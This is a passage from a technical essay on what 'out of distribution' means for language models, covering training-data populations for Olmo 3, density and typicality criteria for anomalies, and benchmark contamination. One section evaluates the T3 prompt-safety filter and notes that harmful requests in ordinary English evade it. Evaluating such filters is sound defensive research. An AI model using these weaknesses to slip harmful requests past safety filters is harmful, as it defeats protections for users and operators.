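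The theorem shows that misleading choices are rare, but not that a particular developer has avoided one, because it assigns no probabilities to the choices. To conclude that, we would have to assume that every choice was equally likely, which Höltgen and Williamson treat as an additional assumption. This assumption often fails. Someone who trains on 2017 and predicts 2018 has divided the records by date, and if incomes are changing, that is the kind of division that misleads. Language model developers choose documents by language and quality, which is even further from a random choice. But an assumption about how someone divided the records is easier to examine than one about an unseen distribution, because somebody could eventually collect the remaining records.

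### Whether the idealisation is good enough for text

A defender can accept all of this and still keep the true distribution as an idealisation, since science has many useful ones. Zhao's account of supervised learning starts from a distribution over inputs and labels, but Zhao warns that one phenomenon may admit several incompatible idealisations, each with its own assumptions. Höltgen and Williamson don't object to idealisation in general, and they accept this one for gambling devices, but they argue that in social settings it hides choices. They cite the Austrian public employment service, which defended a model for allocating job training by saying that its predictions follow the "real chances on the labour market as far as possible". Assuming that real chances exist makes the choice of records and attributes look like a technical detail that needs no justification.

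The defence works well for theorems that hold for any distribution, such as the bound on measured error. But we can't call a particular input out of distribution without knowing which distribution we mean and at least roughly how common such inputs are in it.

Höltgen and Williamson write mainly about data points that represent people. They accept that many languages may be stable enough for the assumption to be harmless, although they mention the treatment of dialects as a possible problem. The claim about stability seems right for short stretches of text. For example, the word after "the United States of" is almost always "America" in any large collection of English.

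A particular thousand-word conversation has probably occurred once or never, so no collection of text gives a useful estimate of how often each possible next word follows it. The proportions of languages, subjects and kinds of document also vary with who collects the text and when. Claims that an input is out of distribution usually concern these proportions rather than the grammar of English. When made about a language model, such a claim could refer to any of at least seven populations.

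### The raw web

The raw web is every page a browser can reach. Nobody has a list of these pages, so researchers use archives. Common Crawl's archive for October 2026 contains 2.16 billion pages. The number varies from month to month, and Common Crawl attributes this to changes in the supply of starting addresses, the policy for revisiting pages and problems running the crawler. A page's chance of being in the archive therefore depends partly on how the crawler works.

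The organisation wants its data to be representative of the open web. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) describes continuing work on languages that large web datasets often overlook, so the organisation has not yet reached this goal. Even a perfect archive of the web would leave out private messages, most paper records and nearly everything people say aloud. It would also give a page that nobody reads the same weight as one with a million readers. Raw web data therefore represents what people and machines publish, which differs from what people read or might ask an assistant.

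### The filtered corpus

A filtered corpus is what remains after developers remove the pages they don't want. Anyone with the files can measure it. Usually only the developers have them, but Ettinger and colleagues published both the corpus for Olmo 3 and a count of what each filter removed from the web pages.

| Filter | Documents removed (billions) |
|---|---|
| Too short or too long | 103.4 |
| Too many symbols or too few letters | 56.5 |
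| Repetition within the document | 32.1 |
| Questionable sentences | 9.3 |
| Lines of digits or stock phrases | 7.1 |
| Not in English | 6.2 |
| Spam and adult addresses | 2.3 |

The figure for language is surprisingly small. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, 49.5 percent of websites were in English in August 2026. That statistic counts websites rather than pages, and the crawls are older. Still, if roughly half of the 252.6 billion crawled documents were in other languages, earlier filters meant to catch short, repetitive or garbled pages must have removed most of those documents before the language filter ran. A filter's name therefore doesn't always indicate which documents it removes.

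Other exclusions were deliberate. When the team collected academic PDFs, it also picked up documents that were not written for the public. It removed those that contained personal information, such as bank statements, and these made up 4.9 percent of the PDFs remaining at that point. The team had good reason to remove them, but the corpus now lacks a kind of document that users may well paste into a chat and ask for help with.

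The parts of the corpus also end at different dates. Its web pages run to the end of 2024, its mathematical web pages to September 2024, and its copy of Wikipedia to March 2023. An event from early 2024 could be well covered in the web pages but absent from Wikipedia. Whether that event comes "after the training data" therefore depends on which part of the corpus we check.

### The corpus as weighted in training

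Developers then decide how often each document will appear in training, and a document that passed every filter may not appear at all. Olmo 3's cleaned pool contains 9.67 billion web documents, but its training mix contains only 3.15 billion, so at least two thirds of the cleaned web documents never appear.

The proportions also change during training. Web pages made up 76 percent of the tokens in the main mix, but 27 percent in the 100-billion-token stage that followed, which Ettinger and colleagues call midtraining. More than half of the midtraining tokens came from synthetic sources. The table groups the published figures by kind of text.

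| Kind of text in Olmo 3's midtraining | Share of tokens | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4% | 10.1% |
| Program code, about half of it synthetic | 20.0% | 11.8% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9% | 54.2% |
| Synthetic worked reasoning | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% | 6.9% |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0% | 0.5% |

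The two columns are very different because documents vary in length. Questions and answers make up about 14 percent of midtraining by tokens but more than half by documents, because most of these documents are short multiple-choice items that a language model wrote from Reddit discussions. Any statement about how common something is in the training data therefore needs a unit.

Two models whose documentation names the same dataset may still have trained on different mixtures of it. For the earlier OLMo 2 models, the same organisation drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from one midtraining collection. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that mathematics made up 20.8, 17.5 and 10.8 percent of these samples, respectively.

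Developers can best measure the weighted corpus because they control the sampling. Outsiders depend on what developers release, which for Olmo 3 is a reconstruction of the sampled data. But frequencies don't capture the order of training, which can matter a great deal. Midtraining supplied less than 2 percent of the smaller Olmo 3 model's training tokens, yet the model's average score on a set of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during that stage. We would badly underestimate how much the model learned in midtraining if we looked only at token totals.

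### The post-training data

Post-training data can be concentrated in a few subjects, although they seem the natural population for judging whether a user's request is out of distribution because they consist largely of requests. The first step of post-training for the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model used about 2.25 million prompts with example answers. Around 42 percent of these were in mathematics and science, and another 30 percent were in coding. Only 3.4 percent came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT.

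WildChat's share of the prompts changed at each later step, to about 20 percent in training on pairs of better and worse answers and then to about 7 percent in reinforcement learning. So "the post-training data" could refer to any of three populations, and casual questions from ordinary users would be several times as common in the second step's data as in the first's.

These proportions reflect what the developers wanted to teach. Ettinger and colleagues removed or reduced some topics they considered irrelevant to the model, including requests for images and excess simple greetings. They also repeated many of the mathematics prompts with different worked solutions. As a result, the data underrepresents the dull or impossible requests that people make. The example answers also contain little human writing, because other language models wrote most of them.

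A developer can count the prompts exactly, but counting how often the model gave some kind of answer during reinforcement learning is harder and requires logs of the whole run.

### The process that could have produced the text

Each of these populations consists of texts that exist. When people say that a newly written sentence is in distribution because it is ordinary English, they are usually thinking of texts that could have existed. They imagine that all the writers and their circumstances form a process that produced the text we have but could have produced other text. This process defines the data-generating distribution discussed earlier, which is one of several candidates for the population that the training data represents.

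An advantage of defining the population as a process that produces text is that a sentence can have a reasonable probability even if nobody has written it before. If the population is instead a collection of actual texts, most long sentences look anomalous when described word for word.

Nobody can measure the process that produced the data directly, however, because it ran only once. Researchers can only fit a model to the texts that exist and assume that texts that could have been written but weren't would follow the same patterns. They also have to decide whether the process includes only the writers or also the crawler, the filters and the weights, and whether it stops at the end of 2024 or continues into next year. They can't settle these questions from the existing texts, which are compatible with every answer.

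Synthetic data are a partial exception. When a language model generates training text from a fixed prompt with fixed settings, it assigns an explicit probability to every possible next token and then draws one at random. This is much like a gambling device, for which Höltgen and Williamson accept that a generating distribution exists. A known process therefore produced a good part of Olmo 3's midtraining text. But the developers often supplied the original documents and discarded incorrect outputs, so the model's probabilities describe only one step in producing the data.

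### The traffic of one deployment

A deployment's traffic is the set of inputs a model receives in a particular product over a stated period, including whatever the product adds to the user's words. The company that runs the product can measure this traffic as far as its privacy rules allow, and some developers have sampled theirs to estimate how often a model fails. A developer generally can't measure the traffic of a model it releases for download, because other people run the model on their own computers.

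This is the population that matters when deciding whether evidence about a model applies to its use. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) use the term "external validity" for whether evidence extends to the people, circumstances, periods and ways of working involved in an institution's use of a system. They argue that an institution that makes consequential judgments about individuals must justify the relevance of its reference population, and that high average accuracy is not a sufficient justification.

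Traffic also has gaps. A product has no traffic before it launches, so its developers have to guess from similar products or a small trial. Afterwards, the records cover only the people who use it. Mukundan and colleagues point out that an employer mostly observes the performance of people it has hired, so it learns little about the applicants it turned away. Similarly, if a chat assistant handles Welsh badly, Welsh speakers may stop writing to it in Welsh, and it will then look from the records as if there was never much demand. Last year's traffic can also be a poor guide to next year's, especially if the company adds a feature or enters a new market.

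### Every input the model can accept

The largest candidate population is the set of all inputs that a model can process. The model's design determines the size of this set. Olmo 3 accepts up to 65,536 tokens at a time and has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^327,680 possible sequences of the maximum length.

The population of all possible prompts has no built-in frequencies. Until someone assigns weights, no prompt is more ordinary than any other, so none can be out of distribution. The simplest choice is to weight all sequences equally, but almost all of them are gibberish, so an ordinary question in English counts as an extreme anomaly. Equal weighting is therefore useless for describing ordinary use. The full set of prompts is still the right population for anyone who wants to promise that a model will never do something, whatever people type.

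A model can also accept inputs unlike any it trained on. Olmo 3 processed at most 8,192 tokens at once during its main training stage and midtraining, and a separate stage on long documents raised that limit. If the developers had raised the limit without that stage, the model could have accepted a 60,000-token report without ever having trained on a text that long.

### One prompt compared with all seven

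Suppose someone pastes in a month of bank transactions, forty lines of dates, shop names and amounts, and asks which are subscriptions to cancel. To isolate the effect of the population, we can keep the description of the prompt fixed as "a text made up mostly of dated payments" and the threshold fixed at 1 in 10,000. All the frequencies in this table are invented.

| Reference population | Frequency of such texts (invented) | Verdict |
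|---|---|---|
| Raw web | 1 in 3,000 pages | In distribution |
| Filtered corpus | 1 in 60,000 documents | Out of distribution |
| Corpus as weighted in training | 1 in 150,000 documents | Out of distribution |
| Post-training data | 1 in 6,000 prompts | In distribution |
| Process: people writing for the web | 1 in 3,000 pages | In distribution |
| Process: the same, plus crawler and filters | 1 in 60,000 documents | Out of distribution |
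| Traffic of a budgeting app | 1 in 5 messages | In distribution |
| Traffic of a homework helper | 1 in 400,000 messages | Out of distribution |
| Every possible input, weighted equally | Effectively 0 | Out of distribution |

Whether price lists and published accounts count as out of distribution may change several times along the training pipeline. They are common on the web, but Olmo 3's filters removed lines with too many digits and PDFs in which numbers made up more than a fifth of the content, so a corpus built that way would contain fewer of them. Olmo 3's quality grades favoured explanations and conversations, which would probably reduce the share of price lists and accounts further. Post-training might then make them more common again, since Olmo 3's example answers cover about 5,000 prompts from a collection of tasks on tables.

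The two rows for the hypothetical process repeat figures from the raw web and the filtered corpus because, without a better model of the writers, an analyst has no other evidence to estimate them from. Calling the population a process changes only what the figures are supposed to mean.

The prompt's frequency differs so much between these populations that a different threshold would change some of the verdicts without removing the disagreement. At 1 in 100,000, the prompt would also be in distribution for the filtered corpus, but not for the weighted corpus or the homework helper. At 1 in 1,000, it would be in distribution only for the budgeting app.

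The developer of the model could therefore tell the budgeting company that bank statements are out of distribution, and the company could reply that it receives them all day. Both claims can be true, just as, in Hájek's view, probabilities given different conditions can differ without contradiction. If the model overlooks one subscription in twenty on these statements, it does so whichever row of the table we use. The rarity of bank statements in training may help explain the mistakes, and their frequency among the company's messages, a fifth of the total, shows how much the mistakes matter.

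## What makes a single input anomalous

Even if we have chosen a population and know the probability of every possible input in it, we still need a rule for deciding which inputs are anomalous. The measure r(x; P, d) required choosing a description, such as the language of a prompt. Researchers who build detectors have often tried to avoid that choice by using only the probabilities. Four criteria are common, and they can give different results even for a series of coin flips.

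### One hundred heads

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) discusses a process like flipping a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time. If we flip the coin 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 3 trillion. Any particular sequence with 75 heads is about 850 billion times less probable. But there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such sequences, so we get exactly 75 heads about 9 percent of the time.

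| Criterion | An input is anomalous if | Verdict on 100 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Support | it has zero probability | Ordinary |
| Density | its probability (or density) is low | Ordinary, since no sequence is more probable |
| Typical set | its log-probability is far from the average | Anomalous |
| Likelihood ratio, against a fair coin | the fair coin explains it better | Ordinary |
| Likelihood ratio, against a two-headed coin | the two-headed coin explains it better | Anomalous |

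The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes possible under it. Every sequence of heads and tails is possible here, so the first criterion can't flag any of them.

The typical set needs a short calculation. The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. The average surprise per flip, called the entropy H, is 0.81 bits for this coin. A sequence of n flips belongs to the typical set, with tolerance ε, if

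| −(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H | ≤ ε

With ε at 0.2, this set contains the sequences with 63 to 87 heads, which together have a probability above 99 percent. A run of 100 heads falls outside the set because it is too probable, with only 0.42 bits of surprise per flip.

### Why the densest point is not a typical one

Images are usually modelled as points in a continuous space, where any exact point has probability zero. The second criterion therefore uses density, which is probability per unit of volume. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system should flag inputs that have low density under a model of the training data.

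In many dimensions, the points with the highest density may almost never occur. For example, a Gaussian, or bell curve, in d dimensions has its highest density at the centre. If each coordinate varies independently around zero with standard deviation σ, the squared distance of a draw from the centre is a sum of d terms that each average σ², so when d is large the distance is nearly always close to σ√d.

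A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. In a standard Gaussian with that many dimensions, almost every draw lies about 55 standard deviations from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at that distance, but the chance that a draw lands within half that distance is below 1 in 10⁴²⁴. This is because halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by about 10⁹²⁵, which far outweighs the gain in density.

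*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) gives the example of a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. The grey image has the highest density of any image, but samples from the distribution almost never resemble it.

Density can mislead in one dimension too. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, consider a model that has perfectly learned a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and outside data from a Gaussian with the same centre but a smaller standard deviation, ε. The average log-density under the model is (1 − ε²)/2 higher for the outside data than for data from the learned distribution, because the outside data cluster where the density is greatest. They conclude that low density is a reasonable sign of an outlier but a poor way to tell whether data came from a different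 distribution.

### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues made this problem well known in 2018 with *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, which tested models that assign a density to every image. They trained one on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the average surprise per number in the image. It was 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 bits for the house numbers of SVHN. Over a whole image, the model found the house numbers about 3,300 bits less surprising, even though it had not been trained on them.

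The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and with two other kinds of model. But a model trained on house numbers gave photographs a lower likelihood. The proposed explanation resembles the narrow Gaussian example. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs but vary less, so they lie in the dense middle of the distribution.

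The model trained on photographs never produced anything that looked like a house number, which suggested to the team that house numbers might lie outside its typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test in 2019. The test averages the surprise of a batch of one or more inputs, compares it with the average for the training data, and flags the batch if the gap is larger than almost any found for held-out data. It caught several cases that density had missed, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between kinds of model. It also misses outside data whose typical set lies within the model's own.

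*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists five families of remedies for this problem and criticizes them all for reducing the evidence to one or a few numbers.

### Objections to typicality

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath regard the typical set as an arbitrary choice. People usually justify it on the grounds that it is small and holds nearly all the probability. But we could replace one sequence with 75 heads in the coin's typical set with the sequence of 100 heads. The new set would be the same size and slightly more probable, so by the same justification the all-heads sequence would be ordinary and the removed sequence anomalous.

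This criticism of the usual justification is fair, but the typical set has a better justification. If we describe a sequence by its number of heads, 75 heads comes up 9 percent of the time and 100 almost never does. For this coin, the number of heads determines the log-probability, so the typical set contains the sequences whose log-probability is common. The typical set therefore depends on how we describe sequences, and whether that description is a good one depends on what we want to detect.

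It can be proved that no test detects every kind of anomaly. A test gives each input a score, and many different inputs share the same score. Another distribution can therefore produce the same scores equally often with different inputs, and the test does no better than guessing at telling the two distributions apart. Imagine a machine that simulates a series of coin flips. It draws the number of heads with the correct frequencies but always lists the heads first. Almost anyone would notice the pattern after a few sequences, but density and typicality tests would both miss it because each sequence has an ordinary probability. A detector can only be good at finding particular kinds of anomaly, so someone has to specify which kinds matter.

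For the house numbers, the three prefer the criterion of support. They argue that sampling from the CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number, even with infinitely many samples, so the true density there should be zero and the model's estimate is wrong. A very small error would be enough to make house numbers more probable than photographs. Suppose there are a million equally likely photographs and 100 house numbers that should have zero probability. If a model wrongly assigns 0.01 percent of the total probability to the house numbers, split equally, each becomes slightly more probable than any photograph. Yet the model would produce a house number only about once in 10,000 draws.

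They concede that nobody can test whether the two supports are separate. Adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to every photograph would give every possible image nonzero density, including every house number. Whether a house number has zero density therefore depends on the process we assume produced the photographs, and we can't determine that process from the 60,000 that exist.

### Le Lan and Dinh's argument

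Le Lan and Dinh (2021) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models would not solve the problem. They show that even if we knew the true density exactly, and it were positive everywhere, it would not determine which inputs are anomalous.

A distribution doesn't determine which of its outcomes are anomalous. Suppose we want to call 95 percent of cases ordinary. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, we could choose the values between −1.96 and 1.96, every value above −1.64, or every value except those within 0.06 of the centre. Infinitely many other regions also hold exactly 95 percent of the probability. Flagging low-density values as anomalous selects the region between −1.96 and 1.96, and that choice needs a justification.

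Their second step is the principle that, with unlimited data, storing an image in a different format should not change whether it is anomalous, just as it doesn't change whether it shows a cat. The image contains the same information whether we store it as pixel values or in any other format that we can convert back.

Density violates this principle. If f converts each x into a new coordinate without losing information, then in one dimension

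density at f(x) = density at x ÷ | f′(x) |

Here f′(x) measures how much the conversion stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density because it spreads the same probability over more room, and squeezing raises it. Suppose the brightness x of photographs runs from 0 to 1 with density 2x, so bright photographs are more common. We can compare a dark photograph at 0.1 with a bright one at 0.9.

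| How we record brightness | Density at the dark photograph | Density at the bright photograph |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

The two photographs are the same in every row, and so is the 1 percent chance that a random photograph is darker than the dark one. But the dark photograph has the lower density in the first row and by far the higher density in the last.

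The middle row is an example of the general result. There, x² is the probability of drawing a brightness of x or less, and replacing a continuous variable with this kind of probability always makes it uniform. With many variables, we can convert the first, then the second given the first, and so on, until the whole distribution is uniform over a cube. Every point then has the same density, so no density threshold can separate them. The typicality test also fails, because every point has exactly the average log-density.

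Le Lan and Dinh go further, showing that for almost any choice of a positive score for each input, there is a conversion that makes the density equal to that score, and it only has to alter one coordinate. Even if the distribution is required to be a standard one, in two or more dimensions there is always a conversion that swaps the densities of a chosen ordinary point and a chosen anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

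Most of these conversions, such as recording brightness as x⁴, are contrived, but the usual formats were not designed for finding anomalies either. In one of Le Lan and Dinh's examples, an image has mostly near-black pixels and a few white ones. The near-black shades cover a thousand times as much of the colour space as white does, which lowers their density to white's level. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalous, whereas a density-based test would flag one particular shade of dark grey.

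The argument doesn't rule out using density in coordinates that someone has good reason to choose. Choosing coordinates amounts to choosing a description, because it determines how much volume each kind of input occupies. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath point out that the support criterion still works after a change of coordinates, because an impossible input remains impossible. But that criterion can't identify anomalies that are possible but rare.

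### Comparing an input with a background

A likelihood ratio compares the density of an input in two distributions:

LR(x) = p_background(x) / p_population(x)

A high ratio means the background distribution explains the input better. If the anomalies come from the background distribution, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test catches more of them for the same rate of false alarms. The ratio also passes Le Lan and Dinh's test, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor.

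The drawback is that someone has to specify the background, which is a guess about what anomalies look like. Zhang and Wischik show that many detectors implicitly rely on such a guess. Flagging low density, for instance, gives the same ranking as a likelihood ratio with a constant background, so it assumes that anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. The coordinates matter so much because anomalies spread evenly over x are not spread evenly over x⁴.

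Researchers have tried many other backgrounds. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) trains a second model on corrupted versions of the familiar inputs, so that general features such as the background of an image cancel out. For text, *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) corrupts sentences by replacing words at random. Another approach uses the size of a compressed image file, which is larger for complicated images.

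### What changes for text

Text is made of discrete tokens, so a language model gives each sequence a probability rather than a density. A probability does not depend on volume, so the formula for changing the coordinates of a density does not apply. The support criterion is of little use because language models normally give every token a nonzero probability at every step, so no text that the model can process is strictly impossible.

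The most obvious problem with using low probability to flag anomalous texts is that longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is at most one. At an average of 3 bits of surprise per token, a ten-token text has a probability of about one in a billion, and a 1,000-token text about 1 in 10⁹⁰³. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) treated long posts from internet discussion groups as in-distribution and short sentences from film reviews as out-of-distribution. Flagging low-probability texts gave an AUROC of 0.8 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the short review sentences nearly always had higher probabilities than the posts.

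Averaging surprise over tokens gives a fairer comparison between texts of different lengths. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is 2 raised to this average. But the average depends on how the software splits the text into tokens. Suppose two sentences each have 60 characters and 60 bits of surprise, but one splits into 12 tokens and the other into 30. The first has 5 bits per token and the second has 2, although both have 1 bit per character. A language whose words the software splits into many small tokens can therefore look less surprising per token than another language that is equally surprising per character.

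Averaging likelihood over tokens doesn't always reveal unfamiliar text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) reports that a model trained to summarise one collection of news articles had lower perplexity on a different collection than on the one it was trained on.

Language models also have a typical set. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that when a model generates a long text, the average surprise per token is almost certainly close to the average entropy of the model's predictions over that text. The proof holds even though each token, unlike a coin flip, can depend on all the earlier ones.

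Because this entropy is recalculated for each text, the criterion is more lenient than it was for the coin. If a text repeats one sentence for pages, the model soon predicts each word with near certainty. Both the surprise and the entropy are then close to zero, so the text can count as typical. The theorem also doesn't cover people's prompts, because it is about text that the model generates.

A likelihood ratio removes most of the effect of length, since both models multiply probabilities over the same tokens. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use a pretrained model as the background model and train a copy of it further on the familiar data to get the population model. On the posts and film reviews, this raised the AUROC from 0.8 percent to 100 percent.

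Using a pretrained model as the background scored 87 percent on a set of spam text messages, while plain probability scored 96 percent. The pretrained model represents ordinary human language, and spam messages don't fit it well because spammers misspell words on purpose to avoid filters.

The result also depends on which text we judge. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues took models specialised in mathematics and law and tried to detect general questions by applying the ratio to the question, the model's answer or both.

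| Specialised model, tested against general questions from SQuAD 2.0 | Question alone | Answer alone | Question and answer together | Answer, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21% | 64% | 65% | 74% |
| Law | 25% | 91% | 20% | 39% |

Judging only the question ranks most pairs in the wrong order for both models. The answer given the question is the best unit for mathematics but does worse than guessing for law. No theory predicted which unit would work, and a developer who chose one after seeing these scores would be relying on examples of the anomalies.

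Even the exact probability of a text may be the wrong quantity for judging whether it is anomalous. "Where is my parcel?" and "Where's my parcel?" are different sequences with different probabilities, but an engineer may want to treat them as the same question. Le Lan and Dinh note that probabilities for discrete inputs depend on how we group the possibilities, much as densities for continuous inputs depend on the coordinates we use.

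### *Trust the Typical* and its reference prompts

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, apply these ideas to language model safety. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, but their system, T3, learns only from safe prompts and flags anything that differs too much from them.

T3 passes each prompt through three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each model, it draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain a fixed number of that prompt's nearest neighbours. It then measures whether a new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. Two more measurements use a ball around the new prompt. The size of that ball depends on the other prompts being checked, so they can slightly affect the verdict.

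This gives twelve measurements per prompt. One version of T3 fits a Gaussian mixture, a sum of several bell curves, to the measurements from safe prompts, then flags a new prompt if its measurements have a low density under that mixture. Despite T3's name, this version uses the density criterion rather than the typical set. Its coordinates come from embedding models, and it avoids the problem of raw probabilities by relying on those models to determine which texts are similar.

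T3 detects offensive language well. On one set of offensive posts, a second version of T3 can catch 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of safe prompts, compared with 52 percent for the best competing system. T3 is less consistent on prompts written to get harmful answers from a model. Its two versions have AUROCs of 97 and 96 percent on one such set, but 68 and 58 percent on another, XSTest, where several ordinary safety filters do better.

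Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks are out of distribution by definition because they must depart from natural language. The XSTest result counts against this, since a harmful request can be written in ordinary English.

T3's boundary is based on about 40,000 prompts from three public instruction datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. These prompts differ from both the model's training data and the traffic of any particular product. Someone considered them acceptable, so the boundary reflects a judgement about what is safe as well as how common different prompts are.

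T3 did no better than guessing when Ganguly and colleagues used a different collection, in which even the "safe" answers contained a lot of profanity. They conclude that the method depends on choosing the safe examples well. They also report that harmless requests about cooking or philosophy are easy to detect as anomalies when the reference set contains only mathematics.

Some of the scores are hard to interpret because of how the tests were built. In the main comparisons, the harmful prompts come from each benchmark, but the safe ones come from the same three datasets as the reference prompts. T3 scores above 95 percent on toxic text in 14 languages after learning only from English. If the safe prompts in that test are also in English, a detector that flagged all Japanese text would do well on the Japanese part, and the score would not measure how often T3 flags harmless text in Japanese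 or any other non-English language.

A company could check this on its own messages and change the reference set if necessary. T3 reaches an AUROC of about 90 percent with only 1,000 reference prompts, so the help desk in Cardiff could probably collect enough from its own records. Welsh complaints would then likely count as ordinary, but so would any abusive messages the staff failed to remove.

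## How close a test item is to the training data

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, and people usually treat a high score on one as evidence that a model can solve similar problems it has never seen. That evidence is weaker if the training data contained the test problems, which researchers call contamination. To check for contamination, someone has to search the training data and choose a rule for what counts as a match.

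### Matching by string, by embedding and by task

The simplest rule compares strings. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words that a test problem shared with a training document. For GPT-4, it looked for shared stretches of 50 characters. Another rule compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that T3 also uses. The usual measure is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

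In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compare tasks instead. They call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The two items may have different stories or use different programming languages.

One example comes from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Problem 125 is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any unbroken stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. For 1001000 the answer is 4, from the stretch 001000. Olmo 3's post-training data contains an exercise to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch in a list of integers. Replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns the test problem into the training exercise.

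| Description | How the two problems compare | Verdict on the test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | The longest run of words they share is "write a function" | New |
| Embedding | The exercise is among the closest 0.1 percent of texts in its dataset | Close, but with no natural cut-off |
| Task | The same method solves both | Old |

People may disagree with the last verdict, depending on whether they consider it trivial to turn the characters into +1 and −1. A programmer who knows how to find the largest sum still has to think of that step.

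Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of a given MBPP problem. This is above the threshold of 1 in 10,000 that we used for the Welsh complaint, so a typical MBPP problem is in distribution by task, even if its exact wording never occurs in the corpus.

### Goodman's objection to similarity

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970) that calling two things similar means little until we specify in what respect. At an airport, a bystander may group the luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. Each would pick a different pair of bags as most alike.

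Counting shared properties can rank documents by similarity only if someone first decides which properties matter. If every set of objects counts as a property, then any two of n objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties. With ten documents, every pair shares 256, so no pair is closer than any other.

Later psychologists accepted that similarity depends on context but denied that this makes it useless. *Respects for Similarity* argues that the process of comparing two things systematically determines which respects are relevant. Amos Tversky's 1977 theory scores similarity by weighing the features two things share against those only one of them has. The weights can change with the context. They can also differ between the two things, which explains why people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

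Semantic duplication is also asymmetric. One MBPP problem asks whether two lists have any element in common, and a training exercise asks for all the elements they have in common. Solving the exercise solves the test problem, but not the other way around. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference.

In the search of Olmo 3's data, a language model judged similarity by following written instructions. For MBPP, it was told to decide whether two exercises describe the same programming task. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, it was told to decide whether seeing the training problem could help solve the test problem, and a shared key insight was enough. The results for the two benchmarks therefore use different standards of similarity.

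The question we are asking can determine which standard to use, as it can with reference populations. Matching strings is reasonable for checking whether a model could have recited an answer. But we need to match tasks to find out whether a score is evidence about problems whose solutions the model has never studied.

### The search of Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text, along with all the data used to turn the 7-billion-parameter model into a chat assistant. This came to about 260 gigabytes. For each test problem, they took 100 close matches from each of five datasets and had the judge classify every pair. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the judge flagged.

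A search found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9 percent of the 468 CodeForces problems. Checking only the closest match for each problem would have found duplicates for 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate.

They regard these figures as lower bounds, partly because the judge missed some duplicates that human labelers caught. Among pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, it missed 30 percent for CodeForces and 17 percent for MBPP. Searching only a 1 percent sample matters even more, because if a problem has ten duplicates in the full pretraining text, a random sample of that size will miss all of them about 90 percent of the time. So the quarter of CodeForces problems without a known duplicate may well have some in the unsearched text.

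The judge also wrongly flagged up to 5.5 percent of pairs that were not duplicates, which inflates the count. At that rate, checking 500 candidates per problem could produce more than twenty false matches, so the claim that every MBPP problem has a duplicate depends heavily on the second check. But false alarms can't explain most of the result. When Spiesberger and colleagues sampled matches at random from the closest 0.1 percent, about 40 percent of the MBPP pairs were duplicates.

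They also sorted a large sample of the duplicates by form.

| How the training item relates to the test problem | CodeForces pairs | MBPP pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming or natural language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
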